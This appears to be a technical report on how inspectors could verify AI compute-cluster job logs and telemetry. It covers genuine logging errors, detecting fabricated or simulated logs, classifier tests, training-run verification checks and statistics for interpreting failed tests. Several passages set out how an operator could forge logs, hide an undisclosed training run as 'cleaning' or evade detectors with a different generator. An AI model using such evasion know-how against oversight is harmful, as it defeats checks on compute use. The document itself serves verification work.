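Large power swings can damage equipment and destabilize the grid. To prevent them, Ardestani and colleagues ran a program on Meta's chips that fills pauses in training with dummy calculations. The program can draw nearly 800 watts per chip, and a single setting turns it on. On a region-scale cluster, it completely removed the power pulses from training while slowing the work by less than 3%. NVIDIA has also built adjustable limits into the GB200, including a minimum power level and a cap on how quickly power can change. Genuine training can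 therefore produce a flat power trace. The dummy calculations shouldn't affect communication between machines, so the inspector could look for the rhythm of training in network traffic instead.

*Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) shows that if batteries or capacitors smooth the load by acting as a linear filter, the load keeps its original period. The swings become smaller, but a sensitive meter might still detect them.

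Hardware can also create periodic patterns in power draw. Kimpson and colleagues found a cycle of two to three seconds in the power draw of a single A100 and attribute it to the chip's power-management system. The cycle appeared whenever the load varied, so an inspector could mistake it for the steps of a training run.

Sensors measuring the same power can also disagree. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in Meta's racks consistently read too high when checked against an oscilloscope and the electrical panel meters. The 70th percentile of each minute's readings matched the panel meters best. An inspector who expected the rack readings to add up to the panel reading would have rejected genuine data.

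To separate these effects, the inspector needs to know each sensor's sampling interval, averaging time and rounding, how the software collects fault records, and when the operator changed any power-smoothing settings. The inspector can check the operator's answers by running a test job that switches the chips between full load and idle on a known schedule. The telemetry would show how quickly the chips heat up and whether the sensors average their readings as claimed.

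## Errors and oddities in genuine logs

Genuine job logs can contain mistakes even though software writes them automatically. While running the Parallel Workloads Archive, Feitelson and colleagues counted missing and contradictory entries in 20 logs and found some in 19. The exception, from a NASA machine, lacks most of the fields that could contradict one another. They consider these logs relatively good, and they never published others because the data were so poor.

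The logs come from supercomputers and clusters that ran mostly scientific work between 1993 and 2012, so their error rates don't apply directly to an AI cluster. The causes of the errors are more general, and similar faults appear in recent data from GPU clusters.

### Logging errors

Nearly all the archive's logs have moments when the running jobs hold more processors than the machine has. Sometimes the log records one job's end a few seconds late or the next job's start a few seconds early, so both seem to hold the same processors. That can't explain the logs that list several large, almost identical jobs that start in the same second and together need more processors than exist. Feitelson and colleagues think this is a logging error. They tried to make the jobs fit by delaying some start times, but their program either proved this impossible or ran for hours without finding an answer.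 In about half the logs, deleting a small share of the jobs, usually no more than 1% or 2%, would solve the problem.

Some genuine logs contain jobs with a start time earlier than their submit time. One job on a San Diego supercomputer has a submit time of 13:59:38, a start time of 13:04:08 and an end time of 14:03:13. It ran for 59 minutes if the submit time is wrong, but for under four minutes if the start time is wrong and the job began as soon as the user submitted it. The log doesn't show which time is right, so the job's processor-hours are uncertain by a factor of 16. Small discrepancies often arise because the clocks of two machines differ, so Feitelson and colleagues counted only discrepancies of a minute or more.

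Other errors come from how software records numbers and times. On two machines at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, some jobs have a time limit of 4,294,967,294 seconds, or about 136 years. The software probably stored −2 in a 32-bit field that cannot hold negative numbers, which turned it into 2³² − 2. In the log of San Diego's Blue Horizon, activity peaks between evening and midnight and is lowest from 10 to 11 a.m. The likely cause is that the log uses universal time, which is seven or eight hours ahead of California. An inspector who read the times as local would conclude that the users worked at night.

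The table gives some of the contradictions and gaps that Feitelson and colleagues counted.

| Log | Oddity | Jobs affected |
|---|---|---|
| ANL Intrepid | More processors than the user requested | 30,948 of 68,936 (45%) |
| OSC cluster | Average processor time longer than the job itself | 27,596 of 80,714 (34%) |
| LANL CM5 | Ran over a minute past the requested time | 36,198 of 201,387 (18%) |
| HPC2N | Succeeded without using any processor time | 73,483 of 527,371 (14%) |
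| SDSC Paragon | Started at least a minute before submission | 27 of 115,591 (0.02%) |

Intrepid's percentage is the highest in the table because the system allocated processors in blocks of fixed sizes, so a small request received a whole block.

A log can also look incomplete at both ends. Most logging systems write a job's record when the job finishes, so a log omits any job still running when the log ends. The earliest entries belong to long jobs that started before logging did. Shorter jobs that ran beside them finished before logging began, so they are missing. The cluster therefore seems less busy in the first and last days, as it would if somebody had deleted records from those days.

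### Changes to the machine and its rules

Some machines were expanded during the period their logs cover. Curie, a French supercomputer, started with 11,520 cores and later gained another 80,640. Feitelson and colleagues advise against treating such a log as one continuous workload, because the two parts effectively come from different machines.

Published figures for a machine's size can also be wrong. Feitelson and colleagues believed that a Cornell supercomputer had 430 processors for ordinary jobs, but its utilization never rose above about 78%. They concluded that the real number was probably 338, and old web pages later suggested 336. An inspector could use the same method on an AI cluster. If utilization has a flat ceiling well below 100%, the operator may have declared more chips than the scheduler could allocate.

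Rule changes can be harder to see. The Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm limited jobs on its 100-node machine to 4 hours on weekdays, 15 hours on weeknights and 60 hours at weekends. Users adapted by submitting almost all requests for more than 15 hours on Friday afternoons. The Parallel Workloads Archive's *The Swedish Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) IBM SP2 log* reports that the rules changed twice in 11 months. Until 6 June 1997, no job could run past 7 a.m. or 4 p.m. on a weekday. A job that ran from 6 to 11 on a Tuesday morning would therefore have broken the rules in May but not in late June.

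A new scheduler can change the mix of jobs that a machine runs. In March 1996, another Livermore machine received a scheduler that made large jobs easier to run. By October, the share of resources going to 32-processor jobs had fallen by two thirds, and the share going to jobs with 64, 128 or 256 processors had more than doubled. If the reference log came from before March, the comparison described earlier could reject the genuine October log.

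### Unusual users

In the NASA log, 56.8% of the jobs run the same command, which prints the name of the current directory. Administrators ran it on a single node to check that the machine was responding. An inspector could easily mistake these roughly 24,000 identical entries for filler.

One person can also dominate a log. A user of HPC2N, a Swedish cluster, submitted 305,178 of its 527,371 jobs, or 57.8%. These jobs were mostly small or short, and removing them lowers the cluster's utilization only from 70.2% to 60.2%. Downey and Feitelson describe a shorter burst at Los Alamos in *The Elusive Goal of Workload Characterization*. In most weeks users ran fewer than 600 jobs of any one size, but in two of the weeks they ran 3,662 and 1,346 jobs on 128 nodes. A single user ran the extra jobs over ten days.

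Users normally come and go throughout a log, but in the Blue Horizon log nobody stopped using the machine for good in the first 248 days, by which time 307 people had used it. Only ten of the 467 users stopped in the first 20 months. Feitelson and colleagues could not explain this pattern. A forger who kept every invented user active for a long time would produce it too, but nobody has suggested that this log is false.

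### Faults in recent data

The Slurm scheduler can fail to record when a job ends. Jacobsen (2017), in *sacctmgr show runawayjobs not finding runawayjobs*, investigated why the Edison supercomputer seemed to have delivered twice its maximum possible hours in one day. Slurm's control program had crashed, leaving several jobs without an end time, so the accounting kept counting hours for them. One of these jobs used 5,000 nodes, which made the error obvious, but a missing end time on a small job might have gone unnoticed.

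Repairing such records creates another oddity. Slurm has a command that finds these "runaway" jobs and offers to fix them. According to Arch Linux's copy of the manual, the repair sets the end time to the latest of the job's start, eligible and submit times, and marks the job as completed by default. A job that ran for 20 hours could therefore appear as a success that lasted zero seconds. An honest operator may also have edited the log by hand. SchedMD's *Jobs that have completed show up as runaway jobs?*, a reply to a customer whose records a software bug may have erased, describes how to enter the correct end times in the database.

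Genuine logs can also lose whole stretches of records. In *Jobs not writing to the database*, a support request to Slurm's developer, Nicole (2024) reports that two of six clusters had stopped sending job records to their shared database. This had happened three times in two weeks, and staff sometimes took days to notice.

Telemetry has similar faults. On Perlmutter, Cankur and colleagues found GPU utilization readings above 100% and suspect that a counter overflowed. These made up less than 0.0001% of the records, but at even a tenth of that rate, five billion readings would include about 500 impossible values. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (2026) counts the rows that arrived each second. One power table normally received 195, but its lowest count was two. The low count could reflect a real gap, or the first or last second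 of the recording.

Traces from AI clusters are also incomplete. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) uses a public trace of 17 clusters that is missing one hour out of 185 days and lists the state of almost every active GPU workload as "Unknown". Only 47.1% of 77.8 million recorded execution periods could be matched to data on how long the work had waited, but in a restricted part of the trace, nearly all the GPU-hours matched. The study attributes the mismatch to gaps in data collection, not to a change in the operator's policy.

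In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025), Lin, Jiang and colleagues had even more trouble with detailed timing records from ByteDance's training jobs. A bug in the recording software had left out some operations. They discarded the 13.9% of jobs that had restarted more than 15 times, and then half of the rest because their analysis wouldn't run on them. A quarter of that half, or about 11% of all jobs, had corrupt records. In the end they could use only 38.2%. These were the company's own records, and some of the researchers worked there, so an outside inspector should expect at least as much difficulty.

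### The false submit times at KTH

Administrators of the KTH machine, the Swedish supercomputer mentioned earlier, sometimes faked submit times to give jobs a higher priority. The scheduler generally ran jobs in the order they entered the queue, so an earlier submit time moved a job forward. The false times also ended up in the log.

The log has no column for submit time. The archive's maintainers calculated it by subtracting the recorded wait from the start time, which gave the wrong answer for jobs whose entry time an administrator had changed. If a user submitted a job at 13:00, an administrator changed its entry time to 08:00, and it started at 14:00, the log would show a wait of six hours, so the calculated submit time would be 08:00.

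The administrators told the archive about the practice, and the unaltered submit time in each job ID made it possible to find the affected jobs. A job cannot enter the queue before it exists, so the maintainers used the later of the two times:

submit = max(start − wait, time in the job ID).

In the example, this restores 13:00. The rule changed the submit time of 46 jobs out of 28,490.

A test of distributions would almost certainly have missed the false submit times. Changing 46 of the log's 28,490 submit times shifts the cumulative distribution by at most 0.0016, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's 5% critical value for two independent logs of this size is about 0.011. A digit test might have missed them too, since the false times could have had ordinary digits. They were detectable only because the log held the same information twice and the administrators had altered one copy.

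An inspector can look for similar duplication in other logs. *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026) describes a Slurm log from a French research center in which job IDs follow the order of submission. If an operator changed a job's submit time to a week earlier, its ID would be too high for its new place in the sequence. Jobs that return to the queue can also be out of order in a genuine log, because Slurm resets their submit times.

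Disagreement between two fields doesn't prove falsification. The HPC2N log gives the number of nodes directly for 89,903 jobs and also has fields from which that number can be calculated. The given and calculated numbers differ for 6,428 of these jobs, or about 7%, a much higher rate than at KTH. The KTH discrepancies were informative because they all made jobs look older, which is what the administrators needed, and because the administrators had admitted the practice.

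### Honest logs that fail simple tests

An inspector who rejected every log with utilization above 100% would reject nearly the whole archive. Tests for a normal daily cycle, a realistic failure rate or a reasonable mix of users would wrongly flag other genuine logs. On one new and unstable Livermore machine, 90% of the jobs failed, nearly all within five seconds. With false alarms this common, an inspector could conclude little from a log failing one of these tests.

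Statistics that depend on extreme values are unreliable. Downey and Feitelson studied the processor-seconds used by 50,864 jobs at Cornell. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 29.9, but it fell to 7.1 when they left out five records. They point out that in heavy-tailed data it may be impossible to tell an error from a genuine but unusually large job. When they divided the log into odd- and even-numbered records, the coefficient was 10.1 in one half and 37.5 in the other, though the medians differed by only about 1%. An inspector given the halves as separate logs might have thought one was fabricated.

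Checking the supposed cause of an oddity is more useful than counting oddities. A time-zone error moves every timestamp by the same number of hours, so reversing the shift should restore a normal working day. If a crash left jobs without end times, the excess utilization should begin at the crash, and the power readings should show when those jobs really stopped. The inspector's own software needs checking too. In the archive's first conversion of the KTH log, all the timestamps were wrong by one or two hours, partly because of a daylight saving error.

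### Logs without any faults

If genuine logs usually contain errors, a log without any may deserve scrutiny. A script that generates jobs from a few rules won't produce records of crashes or disagreeing clocks unless the programmer adds them.

The strength of this argument depends on how common the errors are. If each record has a small probability q of containing a fault, independently of the others, the chance that n records contain none is

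(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nq).

*AGOCS* (2025), which presents a simulator based on Google's 2011 trace, reports missing fields in about 0.0008% of that trace's job events. At that rate, a million events would contain eight faults on average, and if faults were independent, the chance of none would be about 1 in 3,000. But faults tend to come in groups, since one crash can damage thousands of records, so a genuine log is more likely to have no faults than this figure suggests.

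The absence of one particular fault is weak evidence of fabrication. Of the 17 archive logs with submit times, only six include a job recorded as starting a minute or more before it was submitted. A log with no contradictions, gaps, restarts or odd users would be much more unusual.

Even then, the operator may have cleaned the log before handing it over. About half of the logs in the Parallel Workloads Archive have cleaned versions. For HPC2N, the archive's *HPC2N Seth* recommends one that omits 324,500 jobs, more than 60% of the total. The archive's standard conversion also replaces small negative waiting times with zero and large negative ones with the code for missing data, which automatically removes some of the contradictions.

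Researchers also clean recent logs before using them. *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (2026) drops from a French supercomputer's log every requeued job and every job that ended in a node failure, because these jobs produced duplicate job IDs. The cleaned log contains no node failures, an absence that would be suspicious in a raw log. *Evaluating Malleable Job Scheduling in HPC Clusters using Real-World Workloads* (2026) removes machine-sharing jobs from one log and merges records that the logging system had split by day. According to the study, the data looks "realistic" only after this cleaning.

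Cleaning a log often leaves signs. The HPC2N log has gaps in its numbering where jobs are missing, because the archive keeps the original job numbers. The archive also publishes the original file and the rules for removing jobs. An inspector could ask an operator for its original file and removal rules, then run the cleaning again to see whether it produces the log the operator supplied. The removed jobs also need checking, because an operator could hide a training run by calling its deletion "cleaning". The number of deleted rows is a poor measure of how much work is missing. The HPC2N user's jobs made up more than half of the log but only about a seventh of the processor time, and a single deleted row could represent months of training.

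## Whether simulated logs can pass as real

An operator could generate a log with a program trained on genuine ones instead of inventing numbers by hand. Whether an inspector could detect the forgery would depend on how far the generated records differ from genuine ones and how many records there are.

### The theoretical limit

Suppose genuine logs follow a probability distribution P and fabricated logs follow another, Q. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of logs:

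TV = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all sets A of possible logs.

Every test flags some set A. Its false-positive rate is P(A) and its sensitivity is Q(A), so

sensitivity − false-positive rate ≤ TV.

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of genuine and fabricated logs is 0.3, a test that wrongly flags 5% of genuine logs can catch at most 35% of fabricated ones. Its AUROC can't exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, or about 0.76. These limits apply to every possible test. If the two distributions are identical, no test does better than chance.

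Total variation is hard to work out for a whole log, because the distances for single jobs don't simply add up. Kullback–Leibler divergence does add up when jobs are independent. It is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio for fabricated data:

KL = Σ Q(x) · ln(Q(x)/P(x)), summed over all possible values x.

The likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) compares how probable the data are under each distribution, and the natural logarithm gives the divergence in units called nats.

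For example, suppose that 40% of jobs fail in genuine logs and 42.2% fail in fabricated ones. The divergence is 0.001 nats per job. Over 10,000 independent jobs, it adds up to 10 nats, a likelihood ratio of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

| Independent jobs | Total divergence (nats) | Typical likelihood ratio | Largest possible gap between sensitivity and false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1.001 | 2% |
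| 100 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.7 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 22,000 | 97% |

A long forged log can therefore be easy to detect even when each job record in it is nearly perfect, but only if two assumptions hold.

The first assumption is that the jobs are independent. If users submit batches of 100 identical jobs that all succeed or all fail, 10,000 jobs contain only 100 independent outcomes. The total divergence falls to 0.1 nats, and the largest possible gap falls to 18%. But dependence can also help the inspector, since a program that generates each job separately won't reproduce the batches.

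The second assumption is that the inspector knows P, here a genuine failure rate of 40%. In practice that rate varies between clusters. Suppose genuine rates are normally distributed around 40% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and fabricated rates have the same spread around 42.2%. The largest possible gap is then about 9%, however long the log is. More jobs would give a more precise failure rate for the questioned log but wouldn't show what the rate should have been, so a reference log from the same cluster would help more.

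### Simulated workloads

Engineers have honest reasons to simulate logs, such as testing a new scheduler or sharing data without exposing users. The early simulators used simple formulas. Downey and Feitelson fitted one to the durations of about 50,000 jobs on the Cornell supercomputer. In their model, the share of jobs lasting t seconds or less is

F(t) = −0.240 + 0.111 · ln(t).

The formula fits the observed distribution closely, with an R² of 0.993 (1 would be perfect). But F(t) reaches 1 at about 71,000 seconds, so the model never produces a job longer than 19.7 hours. About 0.4% of the real jobs, roughly 200, ran longer than that. An inspector who knew this could quickly tell a log generated by the formula from the real one. The model's job durations also vary less relative to their mean, with a coefficient of variation of 1.9, compared with 3.1 in the data.

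Downey and Feitelson didn't consider this a serious failure and thought the model described the system's behavior reasonably well. A simulator can be good enough for testing a scheduler even if it leaves out the rare jobs an inspector would look for.

Later simulators learn from the data instead of using a formula. *GenAI for Systems* (2026) describes one called DoppelGANger, which generates time series such as the requests arriving at a cluster. It trains two neural networks against each other, one to produce data and the other to detect that the data is synthetic. *GenAI for Systems* questions whether synthetic traces preserve extreme values and rare failures. According to *Large Language Models as Realistic Microservice Trace Generators* (2025), earlier neural methods, including one that Bergsma and colleagues published in 2021, typically generate only certain fields or traces with a fixed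 structure. The 2025 paper uses a language model to generate more complicated records, which show how one request to a website sets off calls between many small programs.

The study that came closest to simulating a job log used records from ATLAS, a particle-physics experiment at CERN whose jobs run at about 150 computing sites. In *AI Surrogate Model for Distributed Computing Workloads*, Park, Ren and colleagues (2024) built four generators from the records of 1.3 million of these jobs. SMOTE creates new records by blending similar real ones and involves no learning. The other three are neural networks: TVAE, CTABGAN+ and TabDDPM, a diffusion model that starts with random noise and turns it into a realistic record step by step.

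Park and colleagues compared the four generators' output with real data in five ways, four of which appear below. The fifth compared the categorical columns, such as job status, and all four scored similarly on it.

| Generator | Difference in numerical columns | Difference in correlations | Extra error when predicting workload | Distance to nearest real record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVAE | 0.961 | 0.653 | 5.875 | 0.143 |
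| CTABGAN+ | 1.000 | 0.658 | 10.464 | 0.105 |
| SMOTE | 0.871 | 0.011 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| TabDDPM | 0.874 | 0.036 | 0.826 | 0.025 |

For the first three measures, lower is better. The third is how much worse a program predicts the computing work in real jobs when trained on synthetic ones. The generators differ little on the first measure but enormously on the second, so relationships between log columns distinguish good simulations from bad ones far better than single columns do. The experiments with human forgers gave a similar result.

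The last column measures copying. SMOTE has the best scores for realism partly because its records are nearly identical to real ones. Park and colleagues count this similarity as a privacy risk. An inspector who had the original records could use it as evidence of where the forgery came from.

Park and colleagues call the output of SMOTE and TabDDPM "almost indistinguishable from the ground truth", but they tested only some of the ways it could differ. They reduced more than 100 columns to nine, none of which identifies the user, and treated every job as independent. They did not study weekly cycles or periods of system malfunction, and they expect larger errors where data are scarce. A follow-up, *Towards an Introspective Dynamic Model of Globally Distributed Computing Infrastructures* (Kilic, Park and colleagues, 2025), used SMOTE on similar records and compared the results only one column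 at a time.

Simulators of other computer records have similar weaknesses. In *TraceSynth*, Sehgal, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated kernel traces, which list an operating system's actions in order. To measure the traces' quality, they trained a program to predict the next event and tested it on real traces. Training on an equal mix of real and synthetic traces, instead of real ones alone, lowered the score from 89.8% to 87.2% for scimark2, a numerical benchmark, and from 69.3% to 40.8% for iozone, a test of file storage.

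This score gives rare and common event types equal weight. The program trained on the mixed iozone data still predicted 92.9% of individual events correctly, so the damage was mostly to rare events. Sehgal and colleagues also used rules learned from real traces to correct impossible sequences and values. This barely changed the iozone score, so a generated log can satisfy all these rules and still be unrealistic.

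A simulated log can be accurate enough for most engineering purposes and still be detectable as fake. *A Diffusion-Based Framework for Configurable and Realistic Multi-Storage Trace Generation* (2025) reports that its model, asked for a storage trace with 82.99% read requests, produced one with 81.24%. The divergence is about 0.001 nats per request, the same as in the earlier example, so an inspector who knew that the correct figure was 82.99% could normally detect the error from 10,000 independent requests.

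### The classifier two-sample test

None of the measures that Park and colleagues used directly shows whether someone could tell the two kinds of record apart. The classifier two-sample test does. *TabSCM* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

1. Label each record as real or synthetic and mix them together.
2. Split the records at random into a training set and a validation set.
3. Train a classifier, a program that learns to predict the labels, on the first set.
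4. Measure its AUROC on the second set.
5. Repeat with other random splits and average the results.

*TabSCM* converts the average AUROC into a score for the generator:

score = 1 − (2 · AUROC − 1).

An AUROC of 0.5 gives a score of 1, and an AUROC of 1 gives a score of 0.

The test also estimates a minimum for the total variation distance. With equal numbers of real and synthetic records, a classifier with accuracy a on new records implies a distance of at least 2a − 1, apart from chance error. An accuracy of 60%, for example, implies a distance of at least 0.2. Low accuracy doesn't show that the distance is small, because another classifier might be more accurate.

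*Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) tests its generated tables with logistic regression, which in its basic form adds up a weighted score for each column. If a forger copies the genuine power and temperature columns but shuffles one of them, hot chips no longer draw more power. Basic logistic regression misses this because each column still has exactly the right distribution. *RelDiff* (2025) uses XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, which can learn relationships between columns.

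*RelDiff* also describes a version for linked tables. It adds summaries of the related records, such as their count and the average and maximum of their values, to each row before training the classifier. For a cluster, each row of the job log could include the job's average power and highest temperature from the telemetry. *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies the test to whole sequences of events, because synthetic sequences can follow all the system's rules and still be recognizable as synthetic.

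Researchers usually report results for single records, which understates how easy it would be to recognize a whole synthetic log. An AUROC of 0.52 per job would be excellent for a generator. But if the classifier's scores are normally distributed and the jobs are independent, the average score of 10,000 synthetic jobs would be about seven standard errors from the average for genuine ones.

The test would be harder for an inspector to use than for a researcher, who has real and synthetic records from the same source. If the inspector compared a questioned log with a reference log from another cluster, a classifier could separate them even if both were genuine. As with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the inspector could first measure how easily the classifier separates genuine weeks of the reference log from one another.

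The alternative is a detector that recognizes synthetic data without a matching genuine sample. *Synthetic Tabular Data Detection In the Wild* (2025) explores detectors that work across many different tables, and notes that relatively little research exists on them. General-purpose language models may not be a substitute. In *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (2026), one of the systems tested on separating real tables from synthetic ones classified every table as real.

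### Fabricated tables from a new generator

A detector may also learn patterns specific to one generator and fail on output from another. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) tested this in *TAB-AUDIT*, using tables of results from scientific papers. They collected 1,012 genuine papers on language processing and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write 976 fake ones with invented results. They trained detectors on part of this collection and tested them on the rest. They then tested some of these detectors on 203 genuine papers and 197 fakes written by a newer model, GPT-5.2.

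The detectors use a separate language model to check whether a table's words and numbers differ in how predictable they are. The theory is that a forger can imitate the headings more easily than the results. The detectors also examine the table's shape, such as its number of rows and columns, and patterns in the numbers. Huang and colleagues set each cut-off to flag about 5% of genuine papers.

| Evidence used | AUROC, GPT-4o | Fakes caught, GPT-4o | AUROC, GPT-5.2 | Fakes caught, GPT-5.2 |
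|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features combined | 0.987 | 93.3% | 0.883 | 21.8% |
| Predictability of words and numbers | 0.884 | 37.4% | 0.855 | 17.3% |
| Table shape only | 0.963 | 85.1% | – | – |
| Mismatch only | 0.637 | 14.4% | – | – |

The best detector caught fewer than a quarter as many of the GPT-5.2 fakes. Its AUROC of 0.883 still looks good because AUROC averages over all cut-offs, including ones that would flag many genuine papers. The share of fakes caught at a low false-positive rate is a more useful measure for an inspector who can tolerate few false alarms.

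The table's shape was a much better guide than the mismatch that Huang and colleagues present as their key feature. When other language models were used to measure predictability, the mismatch alone reached an AUROC of 0.756 or 0.794, still well below 0.963. The detector may therefore have learned mainly what GPT-4o's tables look like, which would help explain why it did much worse on GPT-5.2.

The numbers in GPT-4o's tables were also too regular, like those of the human forgers. On average, 42% of the columns in its tables rose or fell steadily from top to bottom, compared with 19% in genuine tables. The most common value made up 20% of the numbers in its tables and 11% in genuine ones. Three doctoral students who judged 25 genuine and 25 fake tables did worse than the detector, with an AUROC of 0.66.

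Even the false-positive rate didn't carry over reliably. Huang and colleagues set their cut-offs using only 51 genuine papers. In a supplementary experiment, cut-offs meant to flag 5% of genuine papers flagged between 4% and 17%. When the researchers applied the best detector to 1,469 papers from a major conference, it flagged 1.2%. Nobody knows whether any of those papers were fabricated, but the low figure suggests that genuine tables differ between collections.

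An inspector could generate forged job logs and train a detector on them. But the operator could forge logs with a different generator, so a high AUROC on the inspector's forgeries would not show how well the detector works on the operator's.

### Checking a claimed training run

An inspector with access to the models a cluster produced can test more than the log's numbers. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents ways to check a developer's account of how it trained a model. The developer hands over the training data, the code and the saved checkpoints. The checks test whether training on the claimed data could have turned each checkpoint into the next.

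The most direct check is to repeat part of the training. The inspector starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data that the developer says came next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. The inspector has to allow for small mismatches because hardware introduces random differences.

Repeating the whole run would cost too much, so Choi and colleagues added a cheaper check based on memorization. A model predicts data it has just trained on slightly better than similar data it has never seen. For a piece of data d and a checkpoint W,

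memorization = average loss on unseen data − loss on d,

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts something. Memorization should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. If it doesn't, the developer's account may be false.

A third safeguard requires the developer to derive the order of the data from a hash, a short code calculated from the whole dataset. Changing even one bit of the data would produce a completely different order, which makes it hard to choose another dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.

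Choi and colleagues tried these checks on a small language model, GPT-2, with a checkpoint after every 1,000 of its 18,000 training steps.

| False claim | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Two separate runs were one | A sudden jump in the model's weights, and no memory of the earlier data |
| Invented checkpoints came from training | No memorization of the data supposedly just used |
| The model trained on less data than it really did | An unusually large change in the weights, and a different result when retrained |
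| The model trained on more data than it really did | Too little memorization of some of the claimed data |

Hidden extra data was the hardest to detect. The memorization check can't find it, because the inspector doesn't have that data to test. Retraining revealed additions as small as 5% of a segment (the training between two checkpoints) when they came from a different source, but the inspector has to choose the right segment. Retraining three of the 18 segments at random would include an altered one about 90% of the time if the developer altered nine, but only 17% of the time if the developer altered one. The size of the weight changes can show where to look, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in a few segments would escape detection.

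The memorization and data-order checks add about 1.3% to the cost of training, not counting any retraining. Choi and colleagues don't claim that the checks are secure against every attack. Combinations of the false claims or small direct changes to the weights might defeat them. The memorization signal also appears to weaken near the end of training. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the data don't exist in advance. It also requires the developer to reveal confidential data and the inspector to have suitable hardware.

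These checks test a model's history, but an inspector could also use the retraining to check the job log. If repeating 1,000 steps takes 200 chip-hours on the same hardware, a run of 18,000 steps should take about 3,600. If the log lists 6,000 chip-hours for the run, 2,400 are unexplained. Restarts and repeated steps might account for some of them, but the operator could also have used the chips for a model it didn't disclose.

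## What an inspector could conclude from a failed test

Even a good test can be wrong about most of the logs it flags. Suppose that operators submit 200 logs, two of them fabricated, and the inspector applies a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The average result would be:

| | Fabricated | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.6 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Not flagged | 0.4 | 188.1 | 188.5 |
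| Total | 2 | 198 | 200 |

On average, 1.6 of the 11.5 flagged logs are fabricated, so a flagged log has about a 14% chance of being fabricated. A log that passes has a 0.2% chance, down from 1% before the test.

The same calculation is easier to extend if it uses odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / false-positive rate.

Before the test, the odds of fabrication are 2 to 198, or 1 to 99. A flag multiplies them by 80/5, or 16, so they become 16 to 99. The starting odds depend on how often operators forge logs, which nobody knows, but other evidence can change them. If an employee's report made the inspector think fabrication was as likely as not, the same flag would raise the chance to 94%.

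The false-positive rate is uncertain too. If the 5% estimate came from five failures among 100 genuine logs, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.6% to 11%. The chance that a flagged log is fabricated would then be 33% at the lowest rate and 7% at the highest.

A 14% chance doesn't justify an accusation, but it can help the inspector decide which logs to examine. The logs that failed would include 1.6 fabricated ones on average, compared with 0.12 among the same number of logs chosen at random. The inspector should still examine some logs that passed, because otherwise an operator who knew how to pass the test would face no further checks.

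### Adding a second test

Suppose the inspector adds a second test with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first test's. A genuine log that fails the first test is no more likely than any other genuine log to fail the second. On average, 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28 fabricated logs and 198 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.5 genuine ones would fail both, so the chance that such a log is fabricated would rise to 72%. But requiring two failures lowers the sensitivity from 80% to 64%. If the inspector instead flagged every log that failed either test, the sensitivity would be 96%, but only 9% of the flagged logs would be fabricated.

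Two tests on the same log seldom have independent errors, because one harmless cause can make a log fail both. Jobs that run to their time limits, for example, can distort the first digits, the last digits and the comparison with a reference log. Suppose that, among the logs that fail the first test, half of the genuine ones and 90% of the fabricated ones also fail the second. About 5 genuine logs and 1.4 fabricated ones would then fail both tests, and the chance that such a log was fabricated would be only 23%.

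| Share of logs fabricated | Chance of fabrication after failing one test | After failing two independent tests | After failing two overlapping tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 20% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 23% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% | 76% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | 97% |

The second test adds more evidence if it uses data from a different source. The scheduler records running times, while the chips record their own energy use, so a fault in one system is less likely to affect the other.

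The inspector can run both tests on genuine logs to measure how often they fail the same ones. Of 300 genuine logs, about 15 would fail the first test. If the errors were independent, on average fewer than one of those 15 would also fail the second. If seven or eight did, the inspector should treat failing both tests as only slightly stronger evidence than failing one.

### Trying dozens of tests

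An inspector could easily think of 40 checks to run on a log. If each check wrongly flags 5% of genuine logs and their errors are independent, 87% of genuine logs will fail at least one. In the example, about 175 of the 200 logs would fail at least one check, and each of those would have a 1.1% chance of being fabricated, barely higher than the 1% chance before any testing.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value cut-off by the number of tests. With 40 tests, the cut-off falls from 0.05 to 0.00125. If the p-values are accurate, no more than 5% of genuine logs will fail at least one of the 40 tests, even if the tests overlap.

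The correction makes each test less sensitive. Suppose a test's scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for genuine and fabricated logs. If it catches 80% of forgeries at the original cut-off, it catches only about 30% at the new one. If the other 39 tests can't detect these forgeries, a log that fails any of the 40 has about a 6% chance of being fabricated, compared with 14% if the inspector had used only the one test that can. So a few tests chosen for the most likely kinds of forgery are better than a long list.

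When tests overlap, the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary. An inspector with a large collection of genuine logs can instead run all 40 tests on each log, note the lowest p-value, and set the cut-off at the level that only 5% of these lowest p-values fall below. If the 40 tests overlap so much that they behave like ten independent ones, this cut-off will be about 0.005, four times the Bonferroni cut-off.

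An inspector can also run more tests than they realize. Applying 40 checks to each of 26 weeks gives 1,040 p-values, and about 52 of them would fall below 0.05 by chance in a genuine log. False positives also accumulate over repeated submissions. If operators submit a log every month and the inspector runs one test on each, with a 5% false-positive rate, about 46% of honest operators will fail at least once in a year, assuming the months are independent.

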